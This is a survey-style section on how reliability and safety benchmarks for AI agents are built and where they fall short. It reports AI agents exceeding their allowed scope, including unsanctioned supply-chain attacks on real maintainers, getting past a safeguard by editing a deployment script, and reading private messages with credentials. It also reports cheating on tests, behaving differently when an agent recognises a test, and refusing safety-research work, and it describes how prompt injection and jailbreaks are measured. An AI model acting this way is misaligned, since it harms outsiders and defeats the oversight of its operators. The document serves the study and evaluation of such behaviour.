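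The errors also follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests the interpretation of images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnham that looked for the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. General capability accounted for the most, followed by what Burnham calls "Claudiness", or strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

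Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics ECI of 160, meaning its mathematics scores are typical of a model with a general ECI of 160. These indices help users choose a model, but each is based on fewer results than the general index, and Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in a domain.

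Abilities can diverge much further in agents trained for one job. Xi and colleagues trained models that improved greatly in the environment where they practised but, on average, only slightly in the others, so no single ability value can describe both changes. Leading commercial models may fit one scale fairly well because their developers improve many skills at once, and a company that trained heavily for one domain could produce a model that doesn't fit. A tester could check whether the scale still works by placing a new benchmark on it using a few models' scores, then predicting the scores of other models released at about the same time.

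## What do robustness and reliability tests measure?

Suppose two customer-service agents each complete 60% of their requests. One completes every booking and no refunds, while the other fails 40% of the time on both. As in the earlier comparison of two agents with equal pass@1, only the first can be trusted to do some of its work unsupervised, in this case the bookings.

Pass^k separates these two agents, but it doesn't show whether an agent can handle a reworded request or a failing tool, or detect its own mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (ICML 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure all of this under four headings. They borrowed the headings from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers judge a system by how it fails as well as how often.

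### Twelve metrics under four headings

| Heading | Metric | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task get the same verdict |
| | Trajectory, by frequency | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory, by order | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
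| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with and without tool failures |
| | Environment | Accuracy with and without changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% stated confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | The gap between confidence and result on each task |
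| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they occur |

All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, let p̂ₜ be the share of runs that succeed on task t, and T the number of tasks:

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run gets the same result and 0 if the runs split evenly. If one of five runs gets a different result, the score drops to 0.36. At their true success rates, the two customer-service agents would score 1 and 0.04.

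Each robustness metric is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the accuracy under normal ones, with a ceiling of 1:

R = min(Acc_changed / Acc_normal, 1)

The Brier score subtracts the average squared gap between confidence and result from 1:

P_Brier = 1 − (1/T) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the agent's stated confidence on task i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that states 90% confidence loses 0.01 on that task if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

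The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety stays outside it.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

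For the prompt test, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For the fault test, a program had a 20% chance of interfering with each tool call, mostly by simulating timeouts, server errors and rate limits. The environment test changed formats but not content. For example, the field `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, and a departure at 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

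After each task, the agent saw its own history and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Better methods exist, such as reading the model's internal probabilities, but most users of commercial models cannot access them. GPT-4o also checked the trajectories for rule violations.

Accuracy rose steadily over about two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and on GAIA their use of resources varied widely.

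Tool faults and changed formats had little effect on most models. Reworded instructions caused larger losses for some models, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less harm in airline tasks, where the agent has few valid actions to choose from, than on GAIA, where it may lead the agent to start an entirely different web search.

The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

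### Better calibration, but little help with single tasks

Calibration improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models, although every agent remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination did not reliably improve. On GAIA, most models' confidence helped somewhat to identify likely failures, but newer models were no better at this than older ones, and some were worse. On τ-bench, discrimination tended to improve from a very low level, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did even modestly better than a random ordering of the tasks.

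A more extreme case comes from CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five coding agents five times each. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence varied with the number of command errors they encountered, but that number was unrelated to success. No agent seemed to distinguish its successes from its failures better than chance.

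If every run had reported the average confidence of 32.1%, the Brier score (here, higher is better) would be about 0.56. If every run had reported 93%, it would be about 0.93. The second set of ratings is almost perfectly calibrated, but neither set helps a user decide which results to check, because all the ratings within each set are the same. The overall reliability score uses only the Brier score for predictability, so it can rise a great deal without any improvement in discrimination.

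Faulty tasks also distort measurements of calibration. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved when they left out the faulty airline tasks.

### How severe were the disturbances?

The contrast between tool faults and reworded instructions is the study's most surprising result, but the two tests were not equally severe. According to the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that still fail is therefore

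0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

So the agent encounters failures on about 2% of calls, rather than 20%. In a task with ten calls, it has only a 19% chance of encountering any failure, so near-perfect fault scores are not surprising.

The reworded instructions don't always keep the original meaning. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, which gives away two steps of the answer. In a sample from a stronger rewording setting, which the main results don't use, a customer's three checked bags become three bags the customer will have with them. The protocol describes a filter for leftover formatting and very short texts, but no check that the meaning stays the same. Some of the measured sensitivity to wording may therefore come from changes in the task.

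### AgentNoiseBench

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the BenchJack team), which has harsher tool failures, gave the opposite result. It adds noise to τ²-bench, VitaBench (everyday services such as deliveries and travel) and sets of search questions. User noise includes vague, contradictory or irrelevant messages. Tool noise includes failed calls, missing data and false information.

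A language model generates the noise by rewriting what the agent receives. The team adjusted that model's instructions to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, and then used the same instructions for every agent. The results therefore reflect performance under bad conditions more than under typical ones.

Scores fell by 20.8% on average, apparently relative to the original score rather than in percentage points. Contradictory requests were the most damaging kind of user noise, and failed calls were the most damaging kind of tool noise. Noise in the middle of a run usually lowered scores more than noise near the start or end. The table shows success rates on τ²-bench for five of the models.

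| Model | No noise | User noise | Tool noise | Tool noise ÷ no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87% | 78% | 56% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73% | 65% | 57% | 0.78 |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 46% | 28% | 0.53 |

Noise can change the ranking. Qwen3-Max led GPT-5.2 by six points without noise and trailed it by five with tool noise.

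Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise because a model can often guess what an unclear customer means but not what a broken database contains. Their results show this difference in sensitivity mainly on τ²-bench. Averaged over all the model settings in their table, success there fell from 64% to 56% with user noise and to 42% with tool noise. On VitaBench the two drops were about equal, from 41% to 33% with user noise and to 32% with tool noise.

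They also report that models with reasoning are generally less robust, because these models invent explanations for the noise. The τ²-bench scores don't support this. Of the eight models tested both with and without reasoning, six kept a larger share of their score under tool noise when reasoning was on.

Whether tool faults or changes in wording cause more trouble evidently depends on how severe the tester makes each one. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each occurs in practice. Dong and colleagues collected some of this information while building training environments. They logged 177,700 tool replies from agents on nine public benchmarks, and 24,510 of them (about 14%) were errors. These errors come from benchmarks rather than customers' systems, but they are a better basis for setting a test's fault rate than picking a round number.

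### High scores for weak agents

Dividing by the baseline makes it easy for a weak agent to look robust. Dong and colleagues report that in AgentNoiseBench, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 26.2% of τ²-bench tasks both without noise and with user noise, a ratio of 1. Their own agent, built from the same model, fell from 62.1% to 53.4%, a ratio of 0.86. It looks less robust but completes about twice as many tasks under noise. Testers should therefore publish the accuracy under changed conditions as well as the ratio.

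The ratio also does not reflect changes on individual tasks that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its robustness is still 1, although many users would get a different result. Chance can push the ratio below 1 but never above it, so an agent that is unaffected by a change will still average slightly less than 1.

Outcome consistency has a similar weakness. An agent that fails every run scores 1. The metric depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. For an agent with average accuracy a, the lowest possible score is (2a − 1)². An agent that solves 10% of tasks can't score below 0.64, while one that solves half of them can score anything from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which they attribute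 to the larger models having more solutions to choose from. Part of the reason may be that the smaller models fail more consistently.

Five runs are also few for this metric. An agent that has a 50% chance of success on each task should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

The empty-reply program from the earlier section on faulty tests shows how these problems can add up. It scored 38% on the original airline tasks, and it behaves the same way regardless of wording, format or the state of the tools. If identical empty trajectories count as consistent, it gets perfect scores for consistency and robustness. If it also reported 38% confidence on every task, its Brier score would be 0.76 and its overall reliability 0.92. A reliability score is meaningful only alongside an accuracy score, and Rabanser and colleagues present theirs as a complement to accuracy.

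### Rare disasters and the safety score

The safety score multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for minor violations, 0.5 for medium ones and 1 for the worst. An agent that commits a worst-case violation, such as wiping a database, in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. An agent that commits a minor one, such as misfiling a form, in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), though few companies would consider the two agents equally safe.

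Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because averaging can hide rare disasters. They recommend treating safety as a hard limit instead. Multiplying rate by severity can also hide rare disasters, though the separate compliance and severity scores show the difference between the two agents.

The severity labels are also inconsistent. GPT-4o judged errors using instructions that place exposing personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10 and label that range "high". The conversion to weights treats the same range as medium, with a weight of 0.5, so an agent could expose a customer's data in 2% of tasks and still score 0.99.

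*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers avoid combined scores and set a minimum for each metric before the runs begin, so that a strong result on one metric can't make up for a failure on another.

### Does reliability simply follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate tests because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. They accept that an agent that always succeeded would not need such tests, since it would automatically be consistent and could be fully confident every time. Below 100%, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in the two ways described at the start of this section, and an operator can work around only one of them. An agent can also do well on a benchmark's own wording and badly on a slight variation of it.

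Both sides are partly right, because the link between accuracy and outcome consistency depends on how accurate the agent is. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with 97% accuracy must score at least 0.88, so a highly accurate agent is also consistent. This may be why Nadgir and colleagues found that the more accurate of their five agents were also more consistent. At 50% accuracy, however, consistency is almost unrelated to accuracy.

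The reply shows that accuracy and reliability can differ, but the slow growth of the overall reliability score is weaker evidence that they are diverging. Fault and environment robustness make up two ninths of that score, and most models were already near the maximum on both, leaving little room to improve. The individual metrics are more informative. For example, discrimination on GAIA had room to improve but did not.

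A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time isn't very useful, and an agent that varies its approach may get past obstacles that stop an agent that always does the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can drop or reweight any metric that conflicts with their purpose.

### What the disturbances leave out

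Both studies use disturbances that are easy to generate, but real ones often last longer. An agent can usually overcome a fault that strikes each call independently by trying again, but if a booking system is down for an hour, every retry fails and the agent has to tell the customer or hand over the case. Problems can also occur together, as when an outage brings a wave of impatient messages. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover database migrations, new versions of a tool's interface or redesigned documents. They also used only one scaffold per benchmark, so a scaffold with better error handling might produce a different profile.

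In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. None of the twelve metrics estimates this, because nobody has defined the period, the conditions or the mix of requests for a general-purpose agent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs such a definition, along with records of how much work the system did. In their example of self-driving test cars, the companies rank differently by total failures than by failures per mile. The equivalent for an agent would be failures per hour of work or per tool call, which operators rarely record.

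Pan and colleagues also want tests of how agents recover from mistakes. If two agents book the wrong flight and one notices within a minute and cancels it, the twelve metrics don't specifically measure that recovery. They add that a new model version, prompt or tool can invalidate test results, so operators have to repeat the affected tests and monitor the agent in use.

These tests also reward an agent for reaching the same result despite the disturbance. In practice, a change often means that the agent should do something different. If an airline stops refunding a certain type of ticket, an agent that keeps issuing those refunds is making mistakes, even though its behavior is consistent. To check for this, a tester could change a rule in τ-bench's rulebook, update the expected database to match, and count how often the agent follows the new rule.

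## What do safety benchmarks for agents measure?

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on one safety test and worse on another. In OpenAI's simulation of everyday coding work, Astra misbehaved seriously about half as often as Sol. In a simulated hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. The results are compatible because an agent's good conduct on routine jobs is weak evidence of how it will behave when every permitted approach to a task has failed.

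A "safety score" can measure any of several different things. Harm can come from a user who asks for it or from an outsider who plants instructions in data the agent reads. It can also come from the agent itself, if it breaks a rule during legitimate work or takes a drastic step that nobody requested. An agent can be safe in one of these respects and unsafe in another.

### Reward under a cost limit

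Reinforcement-learning researchers usually keep safety separate from performance. In a constrained Markov decision process, every step produces a reward r and a cost c, and the agent's policy should

maximise E[Σₜ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many episodes, and d is the highest acceptable cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei built Safety Gym on this formulation at OpenAI in 2019. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals, and the cost rises whenever it enters a hazardous area. Safety Gym reports the trained robot's average reward and cost. It also reports the cost per step over all of training, because a robot that learns by crashing does damage while it learns.

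A simpler approach is to subtract the cost from the reward, but then an agent can make up for violations by performing well. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 100 at a cost of 60, and another earns 35 at a cost of 10. After subtraction, the first scores 40 and the second scores 25, so the first ranks higher. If the cost limit is 25, however, only the second is acceptable.

However, the limit applies to the average cost per episode. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode has the same average as one that incurs 2,500 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the others. The Princeton safety metric has the same weakness.

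Benchmarks for foundation-model agents rarely set a limit like d. Most publish a rate and leave users to decide how much harm is tolerable.

### Harmful requests from the user

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent carries out plainly malicious requests. Its 110 base tasks cover 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and variants that add hints or remove details bring the total to 440. Every tool is a harmless imitation. In one task, the user wants the agent to find a seller of fake passports and order one by email. The grader checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for a passport.

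The harm score is the share of these checks that the agent passes. A separate model judge counts refusals. If a refused task earned no credit at all, the two would be related by

harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × average score on the other tasks

Suppose a weak agent refuses 20% of the harmful tasks and scores 30% on the rest, while a strong one refuses 70% and scores 80% on the rest. Both have a harm score of 24%, although the weak agent attempts far more of the harmful tasks. This calculation is approximate, because an agent may call several tools before it refuses and earn partial credit for those calls.

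Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote a harmless counterpart for each task to separate willingness from ability. In the passport example, the agent has to find a consular office and report a lost passport. An agent that does well on the harmless tasks and badly on the harmful ones is probably declining to help, while one that does badly on both may just be incompetent.

The leading models of 2024 complied with many of the malicious requests even without a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Those scores are now out of date. A more recent measure is how long experts need to find a jailbreak that works on almost any request. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a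 roughly 40-fold increase. Experts still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Unlike a refusal rate on fixed prompts, this measure accounts for attackers who adapt, but it depends on the experts' skill.

### Instructions planted in data

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text for an agent to come across when it reads email or web pages. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish AgentDojo from their own benchmark because in AgentDojo the user's request is harmless and the attacker's text arrives in a tool's reply.

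Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as email and banking, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. For example, a user might want a summary of recent messages, one of which tells the agent to send money to a stranger. Programs check the final state of the simulated accounts, so the verdict doesn't depend on a model judge. The benchmark reports three rates:

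- usefulness, the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present
- usefulness under attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal
- attack success, the share of security cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal

All three measures are necessary. An agent that stops work whenever it sees a suspicious sentence has an attack success rate of zero, but it lets any attacker block the user's work, so its usefulness under attack would be low.

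Newer tests include instructions from other agents. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with misaligned instructions on a message board in 52% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra complied in none. The test doesn't show how Astra would respond to other kinds of planted text.

### Rules during ordinary work

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) measures whether agents follow an organisation's rules while they do legitimate work. It attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three business web applications. The rules include asking before a deletion, staying out of restricted areas and not inventing missing data. If the user's wishes conflict with the organisation's rules, the rules take priority.

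The main metric is completion under policy (CuP). For task t, let Cₜ be 1 if the agent completed it and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ the number of rule violations:

CuP = (1/T) Σₜ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0]

The last factor is 1 if there were no violations and 0 if there were any. This amounts to a cost limit of zero on every task, so an agent earns credit only if it completes the task without a violation. The three agents in the study completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. CuP was 18.2% on tasks with one active rule and 7.1% on those with five or more, though some of that drop may be because tasks with more rules were also harder.

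CuP treats a skipped confirmation and a deleted customer record alike. A second metric, the risk ratio, divides the number of violations of each type by the number of rules of that type. It shows which types of rule an agent breaks most, but it favours agents that get stuck before they can break a rule.

These agents are old, and newer evidence comes from OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. A serious flag means conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra changed a deployment script to get past a safeguard. In another, it used a service's credentials to read private messages. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, and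 milder flags were almost equally common for both models.

If the flags are independent, the gap between 34 and 73 is unlikely to be due to chance. The result supports OpenAI's statement that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, at least for this kind of work.

### Harm that nobody requested

OS-Harm, which Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues released in 2025, has 150 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In some tasks the user is malicious, and in others an attacker has planted instructions for the agent. The remaining tasks have a legitimate request and no attacker, so any harm comes from the agent's own mistakes or choices. A language model judges both the agent's success and its safety.

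AISI's test of Astra covers a more deliberate kind of unrequested harm. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave agents a security challenge on a small simulated network. The instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope, which did not include the public internet, but internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. A summary in the agent's context described many earlier attempts, all of which had failed.

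The team recorded how far each agent went towards a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by tampering with software that the target uses. The stages ran from researching an outside project to inventing a false identity and trying to deliver malicious code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra reached the final stage in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. It describes these runs as completed attacks, but they include some in which the simulated maintainer blocked the code.

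Several conditions affect how to read these rates:

- The team switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.
- A language model wrote the scenarios, with guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour. There were 100, and the team ran each one five times with a limit of 200 turns.
- Another model invented every reply from the tools, so the agents had no contact with real systems.
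- Some runs ended before the agent had overcome an early obstacle, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.
- GPT-5.5 attempted only some of the scenarios.

The rates show that an agent can attack someone without being asked to, and that Astra did so more often than Sol under the same conditions. They don't estimate how often Astra would do so in normal use.

Astra's behaviour depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the behaviour most often in early trials, Astra reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour thus depended on an ambiguity in the instructions, as with the agents that looked up solutions to hacking puzzles, but some of it continued after the ambiguity was removed.

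Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of the runs on these ten scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra always received the same automatic reply, an instruction to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as approval. The test therefore measures how agents behave unattended. An operator who answered "no" might have stopped many of the attacks.

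### Two agents with a rate of zero

An agent too weak to finish a harmful task looks safe. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later report on the same test, compared eight models and also examined why agents stopped short of an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in the other runs |
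|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see a way to carry out the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues support this interpretation with a second experiment, in which they placed seven of the models, all except Astra, at a point where most of the preparation for an attack was complete. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 then often went ahead, while Opus 5.5 did not.

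Refusal creates a similar problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, another AISI study, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether models sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but two of them often refused to take part. A model that refuses the work has no opportunity to sabotage it, so the absence of sabotage is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that did the work honestly. Such results should be reported with the number of runs in which the agent made a real attempt at the legitimate task.

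### Do safety scores just track capability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues summarised each language model's results on many capability benchmarks as a single score, then calculated how strongly that score correlated with results on safety benchmarks across models. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with it, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. The study covers mainly question sets, so it isn't direct evidence about agents.

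For agents, greater capability can raise or lower a safety score. More capable models tend to complete more tasks under policy simply because they complete more tasks. If a new agent completed 80% of the tasks in ST-WebAgentBench and still broke a rule in 38% of its successes, its CuP would be about 49%, up from 15%, even though it was no more careful. The share of completed tasks with no violation would stay at 62%, so it is a better measure of care.

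More capable models can look less safe on AgentHarm and AgentDojo. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that, within a family of models that don't refuse, the more capable ones get higher harm scores on AgentHarm. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a similar pattern with planted instructions on AgentDojo, because weaker models often failed to achieve the attacker's goal.

Attack rates in the table don't consistently rise or fall with capability. They rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, but Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5. Those models must differ in something other than capability, such as their training or their ability to recognise a test.

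A safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be accurate, because more capable models may make fewer harmful mistakes. But a benchmark that ranks models in the same order as a capability index gives a buyer little extra information about safety.

### Rare events and mistaken graders

A severe failure may be too rare to appear in a test at all. If an agent causes one with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean test at 95% confidence:

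p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 clean runs, the true rate could still be 5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 clean runs.

In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a test with 1,000 such tasks would have a slightly better than even chance of producing no serious flag. An operator who ran a million of them a day could expect about 600.

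The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. It also assumes independent runs, so repeated runs of one scenario provide less evidence than runs of separate scenarios. Pan and colleagues recommend designing tests to provoke rare, severe failures, as engineers do when they put a component under extra stress. AISI designs its scenarios this way. But a failure rate measured under stress can't be converted into a rate in normal use unless the tester knows how often the stressful conditions occur.

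Grader errors matter more when the events being measured are rarer. Suppose an agent does serious harm in one run in a thousand, and a model judge detects 80% of these cases but also flags 1% of harmless runs. In 100,000 runs, it would flag about 80 real cases and 999 false ones, so the reported rate would be about ten times the true rate and 93% of the flags would be wrong. In OpenAI's simulation, even one false alarm per 2,000 tasks would add 27 flags, almost as many as Astra received. People therefore have to check the flags before the rates are meaningful.

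Judges also make mistakes. Kuntz and colleagues compared the OS-Harm judge's verdicts with human labels and got F1 scores of 0.76 for task success and 0.79 for safety. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Souly and colleagues validated their judges with human review, but their tools still missed some of Astra's remarks about the simulation because Astra reasons in a different style from earlier models. Researchers may therefore need to revalidate a judge for each new generation of models.

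### Agents that recognise a test

AISI considers evaluation awareness a key issue in testing how models behave, and the issue also came up in Anthropic's BrowseComp corrections. It can bias a safety test because an agent may attack more freely than it would in reality if it thinks its targets are simulated, or behave better than usual if it realises the test is about its own conduct.

Both seem to occur. In 89% of its runs in the eight-model comparison, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Sol did so in 24% of its runs, and each of the other models in under 10%. This may have raised Astra's attack rate. However, Souly and colleagues found that Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and that some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. For example, it once dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

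The opposite bias may explain some of the improvement at Anthropic. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that its alignment might be being tested, while the company's newer models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising the test. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When the team asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers.

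Asking a model about an action doesn't reliably predict whether it will take that action. The team rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software maintainer and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the task. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

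Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even when they had said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a question-and-answer safety test would have overestimated how safely these agents act.

### Tests that reached real systems

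The attack by Mythos 5 took place during an AISI capability test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

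The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs combined. About nine runs per model is too few to show much about any one of them. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs on average would still have about a 7.5% chance of getting through nine runs without misbehaving.

AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it not to deceive people.

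Other testers had similar incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, found another case. Help Net Security reports that agents from an OpenAI evaluation breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In the Claude case, a configuration error had left a test environment connected to the internet.

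Isolation is therefore part of a test's protocol, along with the tasks and the grader. AISI now requires a reason for every decision to allow internet access. It is also adding checks that each task has a permitted solution, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, so testers have reason to assume that an agent will look for a way around the rules.

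Even with these precautions, a test network can have faults. In late 2026, AISI ran Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, to measure how well models can break into such systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that internet access was off in every run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a router error that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The error put no outsider at risk, but it made the test easier than AISI had intended.

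Isolation also limits what a test can measure. If an agent has no internet access, a tester can't find out whether it would misuse that access. A simulated internet lets the tester check this while protecting outsiders, but it gives the agent more opportunities to notice that the replies are fake.
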